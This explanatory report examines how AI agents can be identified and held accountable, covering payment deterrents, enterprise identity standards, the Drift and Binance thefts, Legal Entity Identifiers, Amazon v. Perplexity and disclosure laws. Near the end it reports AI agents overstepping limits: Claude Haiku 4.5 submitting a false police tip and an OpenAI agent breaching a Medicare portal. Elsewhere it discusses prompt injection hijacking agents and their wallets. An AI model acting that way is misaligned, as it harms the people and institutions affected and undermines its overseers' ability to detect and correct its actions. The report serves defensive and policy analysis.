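| A price that makes it unprofitable | 0.3 cents | 21 cents |
| Honest customer's bill for 200 requests | $0.60 | $42 |

A price of 0.3 cents per request would make copying unprofitable, because the copier would pay $3,000 for data worth $2,000. The customer would still keep $9.40 of the $10 saving. However, each payment would also have a transaction cost. The median cost of posting a rating on the Base blockchain was about 0.27 cents, and if a payment cost the same, the customer's bill would rise from $0.60 to $1.14. The shop could combine many requests into one payment, but it would then have to keep an account for each agent and recognise the agent when it returned.

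The same method fails against card testing. At 21 cents a request, the customer would pay $42 to save $10 and would stop using the agent. Laurie and Clayton found the same result for email.

The shop can do better by charging for the risky action, submitting a card, instead of for every page. An honest customer usually submits a card once, while the tester submits hundreds. If each attempt costs 50 cents and one card in a hundred works, the tester pays $50 to find a card worth $20. The shop can also refund the 50 cents when the payment goes through, so most honest customers pay nothing. The tester would get one refund and still lose $29.50 per hundred cards. The charge works like a small stake, and the shop can collect it without knowing anyone's name.

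All of this assumes that abusers spend their own money. Laurie and Clayton noted that spammers could use other people's computers, and an attacker who hijacks an agent can likewise use its wallet. An agent carrying $20 could pay for 40 card tests at 50 cents each before its owner noticed. A tight spending limit reduces the owner's risk, but an attacker who hijacks a thousand agents carrying $20 each has $20,000 to spend. To stop that attacker, somebody has to find the hijacked agents and contact their owners, and both are harder when payments carry no name.

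## Agents inside a company: managed identities and stolen authority

Inside a company, a hijacked agent and its owner should be easier to find, because the company issues every agent's identity and can cancel it. Standards and products for managing these identities already exist, but they offer less protection when an attacker takes over an employee's computer or breaks into a supplier that holds the company's credentials. In 2025, thieves got into hundreds of companies' records through a supplier. In October 2026, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance through its engineers' computers.

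### One agent from creation to removal

Suppose a company builds an agent to prepare expense claims. The agent reads an employee's travel bookings, matches them with receipts and drafts the claim. Maria, in sales, is one of the employees who use it.

The company first registers the agent with its identity provider, the service employees use to log in, and records an employee as the owner responsible for the agent. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the agent may keep running with no one responsible for it. Many companies already use a protocol called SCIM to create and delete employees' accounts in all their applications at once. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, describes experimental work to extend SCIM to agents.

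The agent then has to prove its identity whenever it starts. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, lets it do so without storing a password that someone could copy from its settings file. The company installs a small helper program on each of its servers, and the expense agent requests an identity from the helper without presenting any secret. The helper uses the operating system to identify the program making the request, then checks details such as a hash of the program's file and the account it runs under against a list the company has approved. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate for a name such as spiffe://company.example/expense-agent. In SPIRE, the usual software for running SPIFFE, the certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it before it expires.

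Engineers call this check attestation. It shows that an approved program is running on an approved machine, but ten copies of the agent would normally share one name, each with its own key. Attestation also doesn't detect prompt injection, because the injection leaves the program's file unchanged.

An identity alone gives the agent no access. South recommends that one component intercept each request and a central service decide whether to allow it, so the company can change its rules in one place. The intercepting component also logs who asked for what.

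When the company retires the agent, it has to delete the agent's identity as well as cancel its current credentials, because an agent that is still registered may be able to get new ones. The company also has to tell every connected application to remove the agent from its access lists, and transfer or delete whatever the agent owned. An application that doesn't check for cancelled certificates could still accept the agent's last one for up to an hour.

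### A token that names the employee and the agent

Many companies let the agent use Maria's own token. The records then show only her name, as with the shopper's token, and the agent can also read sales contracts unrelated to expenses.

OAuth, the standard that lets one application use another without the user's password, has an extension called token exchange (RFC 8693), published in 2020, for trading the two parties' tokens for one that names both. If the company's rules allow it, the identity provider returns a token with contents like these:

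```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://bookings.company.example",
  "sub": "maria@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/expense-agent" },
  "scope": "bookings.read",
  "exp": 1796127300
}
```

The `sub` field names Maria, and `act` names the agent acting for her. The token works only at the booking system (`aud`), only for reading (`scope`), and only until 12:15 UTC on 1 December 2026 (`exp`). The identity provider (`iss`) signs the token, so the agent can't alter these fields. The booking system can log both names, and the company can block the agent without locking Maria out.

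Token exchange doesn't guarantee this result, because the standard also allows an agent to send Maria's token alone and receive one that names only her. Anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires, unless the company adds a safeguard such as DPoP, which ties the token to a private key that the thief would also need.

If the expense agent passes part of the job to a currency-conversion agent, the next token can list both agents, one nested inside the other. But under the standard, the earlier agent's name is only informational, and the booking system is supposed to base its decision on Maria and the current agent. The standard also doesn't require permissions to be narrowed at each handover, so the identity provider has to enforce that.

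### Microsoft's and Okta's versions

Microsoft Entra is an identity provider that many large companies use. Its Agent ID feature gives agents identities separate from those of employees and ordinary software. Administrators create these identities from a template called a blueprint and name a sponsor, the employee who answers for the agent's purpose and access. An agent can act for a signed-in employee or under its own permissions. Disabling a blueprint blocks every agent made from it. The blueprint also holds the credentials for all its agents, which saves administrators from managing hundreds of keys, but a thief who stole them could presumably pose as any of those agents.

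Okta's Cross App Access covers connections between applications from different suppliers. Normally, if Maria wants an agent to read her calendar, she clicks "allow" and the two applications connect directly, and her employer's IT department may never find out. With Cross App Access, the agent sends the company's identity provider proof that Maria has logged in and asks for access to the calendar. If the company's rules permit it, the provider uses token exchange to issue a signed statement that names Maria, the agent's application and the calendar. The agent trades this statement for an access token from the calendar's own login service. Maria doesn't see a consent screen, and the company can end the connection centrally.

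The two suppliers don't need to trust each other, because both already rely on the company's identity provider to log in its employees. But both have to support Cross App Access, and it doesn't help an agent that visits a shop with no connection to the company.

### What works in one company and fails between several

South finds that existing standards work well when an agent uses several tools inside one "trust domain", such as a single company, while the user is present. The company runs the identity provider, sets the rules and manages consent for everyone. The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) adds that the standards work well partly because agents, as of October 2025, were fairly simple and frequently supervised by humans. Agents have since become much more independent.

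The paper describes several gaps even when agents work within one company. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how an agent logs in to the server that offers a tool but not how that server logs in to the application behind it. Companies often write their own code for the second login. An agent in a team's chat channel serves people with different permissions, and no popular protocol specifies whose permissions it should use. Employees can also tire of approving requests. In one of South's examples, a marketing analyst asks an agent to shift an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of changes in seconds. If each change needs approval, the analyst will soon approve them without reading them. South suggests that the company set limits in advance and ask a person only about unusual requests.

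The problems grow when an agent deals with other organisations. SPIFFE works because the company controls its own servers, which an airline cannot inspect. Suppose the expense agent asks a travel agency's agent to rebook Maria's flight, and that agent contacts the airline's agent. The airline then has to prove who authorised what after several handovers, a problem Otsuka and colleagues found unsolved.

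Token exchange can narrow the permission at each step, but only if the agents contact an identity provider that the next company trusts. Some newer token formats let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. In one of them, Macaroons, the issuer starts with a secret key *k* and computes σ₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*), where HMAC is a hash that needs a key and *id* identifies the token. To add a condition *c*₁, such as "flights under $400", the holder uses the old value as the key for the next:

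σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, *c*₁)

The holder passes on σ₁ and the list of conditions but keeps σ₀. The next agent can add a condition in the same way but can't remove one, because it can't work out σ₀ from σ₁. The issuer knows *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result. The airline can't do this unless it also has *k*. Another format, Biscuits, uses public keys so that anyone can check a token.

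Cancelling such tokens is harder. If Maria withdraws her permission after three agents have passed a token along, there is no way to immediately notify everyone who holds a copy. South considers this problem largely unsolved. Several standards in development would let companies send each other cancellation notices, but every company in the chain would have to act on them. Until those standards are in use, South suggests issuing credentials that work only a fixed number of times.

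South also warns that suppliers are building incompatible identity systems, so an agent could end up needing dozens of identities. WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, contributed South's time to the paper. Criticism of proprietary systems suits a smaller supplier like WorkOS, but companies that use several suppliers would have the same complaint.

### What NIST has begun

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started work on agent identity in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until 2 April. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to agents. The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative,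 which includes research on agent security and identity.

In an August post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) and co-author Ryan Galluzzo argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. A demonstration project of this kind normally produces a voluntary guide. Such a guide would help a company apply the standards, but it would not solve the problem of cancelling a permission across several companies.

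### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that answers visitors to a company's website and passes likely buyers to the sales team. To do this, it needs access to the company's customer records, which many companies keep in Salesforce. An administrator approves the connection once, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, stores an OAuth token for each company.

Mandiant, Google's security firm, found that from March to June 2025 an attacker had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. The attacker later reached Drift's cloud servers and took the customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. One victim,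 Cloudflare, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen customer-support messages and replaced them.

The attacker used the authority that each customer had granted to Drift. Because the tokens were valid, Salesforce had no reason to doubt that the requests came from Drift. The attacker did not have to hijack the chat agent's model or log in as an employee, so stricter logins for the customers' staff would not have prevented the theft.

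Better authentication of Drift itself would have helped. Okta, also a Drift customer, reported that someone tried to use a token stolen from its Drift integration and failed, because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's requests only from approved internet addresses. Tying each token to a private key would also have worked, as long as the attacker couldn't steal the keys from the same servers. Even without either measure, narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, since an agent that records sales leads rarely needs to export customer-support messages in bulk.

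The customers could have cancelled Drift's access at any time, but most had no reason to until Salesloft or Salesforce told them about the theft.

### The Binance theft

Binance keeps some of its customers' cryptocurrency in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet so that it can pay withdrawals quickly. A signing service authorises payments from these wallets. On 29 October 2026, thieves used this service to take about $6.3 billion.

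*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's first report. In June the attackers infected a wallet-team engineer's computer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were and what they did. In September, posing as recruiters, they persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the signing service. Within four minutes, 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP had left five hot wallets, and other currencies followed.

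By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reports no evidence that any of the wallets' private keys had leaked. If none had, the thieves only had to request the withdrawals with the authority of Binance's engineers, and Binance's own service authorised them.

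The AI tool's role is harder to judge. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them, and an independent review will follow. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of the victim's own AI tool the only new element of the attack. The other elements, which included reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, did not require AI. Segal's account is more careful than the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "Vibe Coding"*, which attributes the hack to engineers who let AI write their code. The engineer in June was caught by a malicious advertisement for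 a tampered tool, which could have happened to anyone installing software.

Better authentication would have helped only partly. An attacker who controls an engineer's computer can wait for the engineer to log in and then act through that session, even if the login is strong. If the thieves took the credentials on 20 October and used them on 29 October, credentials that lasted an hour would have expired by then, but thieves who still controlled the computers could probably have obtained new ones.

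Giving the AI tool a narrow identity of its own might have stopped them from reaching the two developers. If the tool ran with the second engineer's full authority, a token that named both him and the tool would have let Binance restrict what he could do through it. If the tool already had its own identity, its permissions were probably too broad. The published accounts don't show which was the case.

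Limits on the signing service would have been a stronger defence. Binance could require two people to approve large withdrawals on separate devices, or cap the total that leaves the hot wallets in an hour. Such rules apply equally to an honest engineer, a thief and a hijacked agent. If Binance had them, the attackers got around them. South's idea of credentials that work only a fixed number of times would not have been enough, because a single withdrawal can be enormous. The credentials would have to limit value as well. These limits would also make honest customers wait whenever many of them withdrew money at once.

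The company cancelled credentials in June, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the wallet team. An employer can also only cancel credentials it knows are at risk. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal doesn't claim this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

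### What managed identities cost

SPIFFE and SPIRE are free, but a company needs engineers to run them. Microsoft charges $3 a month per identity for Entra Workload ID, an older product for managing the identities of ordinary software. Agent 365, Microsoft's package for registering and monitoring agents, went on sale in May 2026 at $15 a month per user.

The table applies these prices to an imaginary company with 1,000 employees and 200 agents. It assumes each agent takes five hours of staff time a year, at $80 an hour, for registration, access reviews and changes of owner.

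| | Cost per year | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence at $3 a month per identity | $7,200 | $36 |
| Licence at $15 a month per user | $180,000 | $900 |
| Staff time | $80,000 | $400 |

With 2,000 agents, the company would still pay $180,000 for the per-user licence, but the cost of staff time would rise to $800,000 unless the company automated most of the work. Busy teams therefore have a reason to register one agent and let the others share its key.

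Surveys suggest this is common. The 45.6% figure for shared keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite comes from a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for controlling agents' access. Strata Identity, another supplier, paid for a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 285 IT and security professionals. Only 18% were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents, and 28% could trace an agent's actions to a human across all their systems. In Okta's own 2025 survey of 260 executives, 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing the identities of agents and other software.

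All three sponsors sell products that address the problem their survey describes, and the respondents are unlikely to be a random sample. The answers about confidence and strategy are weak evidence because each respondent decides what counts as confident or well developed. The answers about shared keys are harder to dismiss, since respondents have little reason to report a bad practice their company doesn't follow.

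## Tying an agent to someone the law can reach

A company can look up which employee answers for one of its agents if the agent misbehaves. A shop on the open web has no such record for the agents it deals with, but it could go to court if it knew whom to sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which links agents to people and companies that courts already recognise.

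### How identity binding would work

A verifier first authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to an agent, to one running instance of it, or to particular actions. Chan and colleagues doubt that every mouse click could be linked to a person, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. For a shop selling shoes, the obvious group is all the actions that make up one order.

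The identity doesn't have to be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it, much as an internet provider knows its subscribers' names and may give them to the police in a criminal investigation. A purchase might then go like this:

1. The customer proves who she is to an intermediary, such as a bank that has already checked her passport.
2. The intermediary gives her agent a signed credential with a reference number, which confirms that a real person is responsible for the agent.
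3. The shop checks the signature and keeps the reference number with the order.
4. If the order turns out to be fraudulent, the shop asks for the name, and the intermediary reveals it if the request meets agreed conditions, such as a court order.

Chan and colleagues leave open who may ask for a name and on what grounds. They also consider putting the identity directly into whatever the agent sends, but a dishonest party can strip it out.

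An agent may need to be linked to several parties. If an employee uses it at work, the employer and the manager who reviews its actions may share responsibility, and an insurer may have agreed to cover some losses.

Banks and other services that check their customers' identities can already attribute an agent's actions to its user. Many websites have only a pseudonym for the user, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other.

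The main benefit of binding an agent to a legal person is recourse. A shop that can sue has less to fear from a stranger, just as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car if the ride-hailing company has checked the driver. Binding would also let courts apply existing law, for example by providing evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal. It could deter abuse too. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. If each account had required a different legal person, he would have needed many accomplices.

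### Legal Entity Identifiers

Much of this already exists for organisations. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted to know which companies were behind which trades. This led to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code given to each registered organisation. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), founded in 2014, oversees the system. An accredited issuer checks the organisation's details against an official source, usually a business register, and publishes them in a free database. An LEI typically costs $50 to $100 a year, depending on the issuer, including an annual check that the details are still correct.

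Anyone can copy a code from a public database, so an LEI doesn't prove who is using it. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds a chain of digital signatures. GLEIF signs a credential for an approved issuer, the issuer signs one for the company, and further credentials can name people who hold particular roles there. The issuer checks the identity of the company's representatives, then meets them in a live video session, where they sign a fresh random message to prove that they control their keys. A vLEI costs extra on top of the LEI, and each issuer sets its own price.

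A company that runs shopping agents could extend the chain of signatures by signing a credential for each agent. A shop would then follow the signatures back to GLEIF and learn which company to hold responsible. This use is still developing. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organisations working on ways to verify agents and their authority.

At $100 a year, an LEI costs a company with a thousand agents 10 cents per agent. A hobbyist who trades as a business pays $100 for a single agent, and one who doesn't trade as a business normally can't get an LEI.

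### The other "Stripe, Inc"

A correctly verified name can still mislead. In 2017, browsers showed a company's name beside the web address if its site had an "extended validation" certificate, which required proof that the company legally existed. To show how little this proved, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a certificate for it. He could use the name because the payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and another US state will register a company with the same name.

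Carroll paid $100 to register the company and $77 for the certificate (*Extended Validation is Broken*, 2017). The work took him less than an hour, and he had the certificate about two days after registering the company. Apple's Safari browser then showed visitors the name "Stripe, Inc" instead of the web address, which would have revealed that they were on the wrong site. Carroll had not lied to anyone, and the certificate was accurate. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox stopped showing company names in the address bar.

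The two companies would have different LEIs, so software that already knew the right code could tell them apart. A customer's agent that had only the name would have to choose between two companies that both passed every check.

Carroll's figures also give a rough price for escaping a bad record. A dishonest operator could abandon the company, register another for $100 and buy a new LEI for up to $100 more. That is far more than a new wallet or subdomain costs, but it wouldn't deter someone who expects to steal $5,000.

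Certificates can fail in a worse way if the issuer doesn't do the checks. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. They cite 2009 research that found sites with TRUSTe's certificate significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dishonest sites had more to gain from being certified.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

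Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser's Assistant concerns whether an operator can stay hidden when the shop already knows the customer. Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" feature had caused the opposite problem. It placed subscribers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, so Amazon had the operator's account but not the customer's. This could make it hard for customers to return goods. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* dates Amazon's first complaint about this to 19 November 2024. Perplexity agreed to stop.

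Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet Assistant in its store in August 2025. Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, says that Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked it when Perplexity refused. According to the letter, within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Kaba also accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

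Amazon based its demand for identification on its Conditions of Use, which customers accept and which include terms for agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to enforce this demand under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In its complaint, Amazon says it needs to know when an agent is at work because criminals can hijack one through prompt injection and reach the customer's private data. It also says that the Assistant may miss the best price or delivery option, and that food delivery apps and travel agencies deal openly with the restaurants and airlines they use.

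In its public reply, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), Perplexity argued that "your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you" because it uses your credentials, permissions and rights. Perplexity also had a commercial point to make, since Amazon had shown its own shopping agent in April 2025 (Engadget, *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*).

The charge that Comet posed as Chrome is weaker than it sounds. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* says that Vivaldi and Brave, which like Comet are built on Chromium, also send Chrome's user-agent string much of the time so that pages work properly. Chrome's own string contains the names of older browsers for the same reason. The need for compatibility explains why Comet would use Chrome's string, but not why Perplexity released a new version to get around Amazon's block, if the letter is right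 that it did.

The courts have changed direction several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | The trial court orders Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of password-protected parts of Amazon's store and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data |
| By 17 March | The Ninth Circuit pauses the order during the appeal |
| 4 August | A panel of three Ninth Circuit judges lifts the order |
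| 18 August | Amazon asks the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit refuses Amazon's request and leaves the August ruling in place |
| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint that relies more on contract law |

In March, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser because Amazon had not given its permission (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). Judges then paused the order, letting Perplexity's shopping bots stay on Amazon for now (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). FindLaw covers the request for a rehearing.

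The main question at the appeal was who was using Amazon's computers. Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be doing at least part of the shopping, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer. The judges disagreed. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that they took "access" to mean entering the computer system itself, and only the customer's browser had done that. They also worried that under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers could become criminals for using an agent. According to MediaPost, the opinion added that a ban on the Assistant "would impair consumer choice".

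Where the software runs is a poor guide to who is responsible for it. Educated Guesswork observes that Perplexity could have put a less powerful model on the customer's computer. The agent would then have worked without a connection to Perplexity, but Amazon would probably have been just as unhappy. A dishonest company could also send its own commands through a customer's browser, and the requests would still come from the customer's machine.

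The ruling may also discourage operators from identifying their agents. Ropes & Gray warns that an agent contacting a shop directly from its operator's servers could be treated differently under the CFAA. This type of agent can most easily sign its requests, so an operator that signs openly from its own servers may take a greater legal risk than one that works unseen through the customer's browser.

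None of these rulings decides whether an agent has to identify itself. The judges limited their decision to the anti-hacking laws and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A company can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the CFAA against the data company hiQ, but later won $500,000 and a permanent ban after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon may find it harder to win a contract claim against Perplexity if only Amazon's customers accepted the terms for shopping with an agent.

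Amazon could enforce its terms against the customers, whose names and addresses it has. In comments on McCarthy's post about the ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could face serious legal claims for not checking whether each website allowed their software. But Amazon has little reason to sue people who are buying from it, and it took a milder approach with Meta's Muse in September. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, but evidently recognised it well enough to block it.

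### Whether the law requires disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule protects people, and an agent that fills a shopping basket interacts only with the shop's server. Under the rule's ordinary meaning, the agent doesn't have to tell the shop anything. If it asks customer service about sizes and an employee answers, the duty probably applies, but the employee would learn only that the customer's side is using AI, not who operates the agent or whom it serves. Chan and colleagues suggest that giving each agent an identifier could help companies meet this duty.

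Since July 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message. The ban applies only if the purpose is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law counts companies as persons, so in principle the victim could be a shop. But it defines a bot as an online account where all or nearly all of the actions are not the result of a person, so a customer's own Amazon account would rarely qualify, even if an agent sometimes uses it. The law fits a Sybil attack better, such as a seller running a thousand automated accounts that pose as satisfied customers.

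A newer California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Their operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user could mistake it for a human. The law doesn't affect shopping agents either.

So an agent can usually visit a website in either place without announcing itself, unless the website's own terms say otherwise.

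### Two incidents

Two cases from 2026 show how much a name would have helped when an agent acted where it shouldn't have. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes such cases, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) covers the reaction in Philadelphia. The police had marked the tip as spam without knowing where it came from. They called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

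If the tip had carried Anthropic's name, and someone had read the message in the spam folder closely enough to notice it, the police could have called the company the same day. A website could automatically alert its staff whenever an agent signs a submission. That would have helped Anthropic too, since it didn't know about the tip either. Requiring every visitor to give a name would have been a bad solution, because witnesses to a murder may have good reason to stay anonymous.

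In the other, more serious case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government was not told until September. That suggests nobody on the government's side had noticed the breach or traced it to OpenAI.

If the portal admitted only approved operators, a signed identity could have let it refuse the agent at once. Otherwise, an investigator could at least have found OpenAI's name in the portal's logs and contacted the company in June. But an agent that works around one restriction might also leave out its signature, so it would be safer for the operator to add the signature on a separate system that handles all the agent's traffic and that the agent can't change.

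Anthropic and OpenAI are large companies that courts can easily find and that can afford to pay damages, so legal responsibility was less of a problem than the delay. Requiring operators to promptly tell anyone their agents have harmed would have addressed the delay more directly, though operators can only report harm they have detected.

### People who stay anonymous, can't pay or don't register

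Chan and colleagues concede that identity binding may be unsuitable for some uses of agents. Someone has to collect the names, and thieves could steal them. People who fear exposure may not report wrongdoing at work or express unpopular ideas, and some would be in physical danger if others learned who they were. A record of what each agent does could also show attackers which ones are worth hijacking.

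Researchers and journalists have similar concerns. In April 2026, the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) announced a brief, written with the American Civil Liberties Union, warning that Amazon's reading of the computer crime laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. A reporter could not use an agent to check whether a shop charges some customers more than others if the agent had to identify itself.

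An intermediary that keeps names secret reduces these risks, but it has to resist improper requests for those names. A whistleblower would have to trust its judgement, its security and the courts of the country where it operates. A visitor can do little harm by reading public pages, so it's hard to see why anyone should need such protection to read them. The case for binding is stronger when an agent orders goods on credit or signs a contract.

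Knowing the name may also be of little use. Arbel and colleagues pointed out that the person behind an agent may be abroad or have no money. Suppose a court orders an offender to pay *L*, the offender owns assets worth *A*, and the victim has a probability *p* of finding the offender and collecting. Someone who cares only about money will be deterred from an abuse that brings in *g* if

*p* × min(*L*, *A*) > *g*.

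Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud brings in $5,000 and a court would order the offender to pay $10,000. If the offender has that much and the victim has a 60% chance of collecting, the expected loss is $6,000, which is more than the fraud brings in. If the offender lives in a country where the chance is 5%, the expected loss falls to $500. An offender in the victim's own country who owns only $300 expects to lose $180, however large the award. Prison can deter people who have no money, but police rarely pursue a $5,000 fraud across a border.

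Small claims also fail because they cost more to pursue than they are worth. If it costs a shop $500 to obtain a customer's name and sue, it won't do so over $120 shoes, even if the customer can pay and lives nearby. Card networks handle such losses more cheaply because their rules determine who bears them without a lawsuit.

One answer is to bind the agent to a party that can pay, such as its operator or an insurer. An insurer would have a reason to check its customers and charge risky ones more. This protects the shop, but hobbyists would have to buy insurance before their agents could do business, and some could not afford it.

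Offenders also have little reason to register. A criminal can download a model whose weights are public, run it on rented computers and never apply for a credential. Number plates work partly because a car without one stands out and the police can stop it. On the web, most requests carry no signature, so an unregistered agent looks much like other traffic. A shop could refuse large orders from visitors without a verified identity, which would keep out some thieves but also honest customers who haven't been verified. The remaining thieves would have to steal a registered identity, rent one from someone willing to take the blame, or set up a company as Carroll did.

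## How costs and impersonation risks compare across the cases

A thief choosing between a stolen identity, a rented one and a new company will compare prices. Honest operators have to pay for their identities too, so "the cost of identity" can mean five different things:

- the setup cost, which an honest party pays to obtain and keep an identity
- the checking cost of verifying that identity at each request
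- the forgery cost, which an attacker pays to create a false identity
- the theft cost, which an attacker pays to steal or rent a real one
- the exclusion cost, which falls on people who cannot or will not identify themselves, or who suffer when their data leaks

The table compares these costs across the cases. An empty cell means there is no good figure for that cost. The exclusion column mostly lists the people affected, because only the AgentValve experiment measured how many honest users a system turned away.

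| Case | Setup | Checking | Forgery | Theft or rental | Excluded or exposed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, January 2026 | free | | free | free during the leak | owners whose keys and messages leaked | agents' owners |
| ERC-8004 on Base | | | $0.0027 per false rating | | | customers who trust the scores |
| AgentValve | a fee equal to the starting capacity | 4 to 21 cents per direct payment | the same fee | | buyers and sellers in 50 of 100 honest payments | honest buyers and sellers |
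| Web Bot Auth | | up to 288 key fetches a day | almost free (a subdomain) | | operators with little traffic | operators and websites |
| ARC and ACT credentials | 0.3 to 1.3 ms of server time per 1,000 requests | 0.7 to 1.8 ms of server time | | | | issuers and websites |
| Code sent to a phone | | | 8 cents to $4.93 | | | websites |
| World | | | | $30 or less in 2023 | people who live far from an Orb | World, which pays people to enrol |
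| Card payments | | part of a $6.07 fee on a $199 sale | | | | shops |
| Legal Entity Identifier | $50 to $100 a year | | up to $200, including a new company | | hobbyists who don't trade as a business | operators |
| Identities inside a company | $3 a month per identity or $15 per user, plus staff time | | | | | the employer |

Checking an agent's identity takes little computing time when the verifier only has to test a signature or a proof. Checks cost more on blockchains and card networks, but those fees also pay for moving the money. Computing time is therefore a weak objection to identifying agents. Registration and refusals are a greater burden on honest users.

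A false identity often costs as much to create as an honest one, because the system can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a cheat returning under a new identity. An issuer can make false identities cost more than honest ones by allowing one identity per person or by investigating applicants, but it then has to act as the central authority Douceur described.

Returning under a new name can be costly even when the name is free. *Tempting the Agent* defines the reset cost to include lost access to customers and the effort of rebuilding a reputation. A platform can raise this cost without learning anyone's legal name, for example by keeping transaction histories and requiring a verified means of payment. On ERC-8004, rebuilding a reputation adds little to the reset cost because false ratings are so cheap.

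### The cheaper of two routes

Some attackers can use either a forged identity or a real one that they steal or rent. If forging an identity costs *F* and stealing or renting one costs *S*, such an attacker pays only the smaller amount, min(*F*, *S*).

Suppose a shop accepts any account with a verified American phone number, which costs an attacker 26 cents. To deter abuse, the shop starts charging $100 for each new account. If people who already have accounts will rent them out for $30, the attacker will pay that instead, and any charge above $30 deters only honest newcomers.

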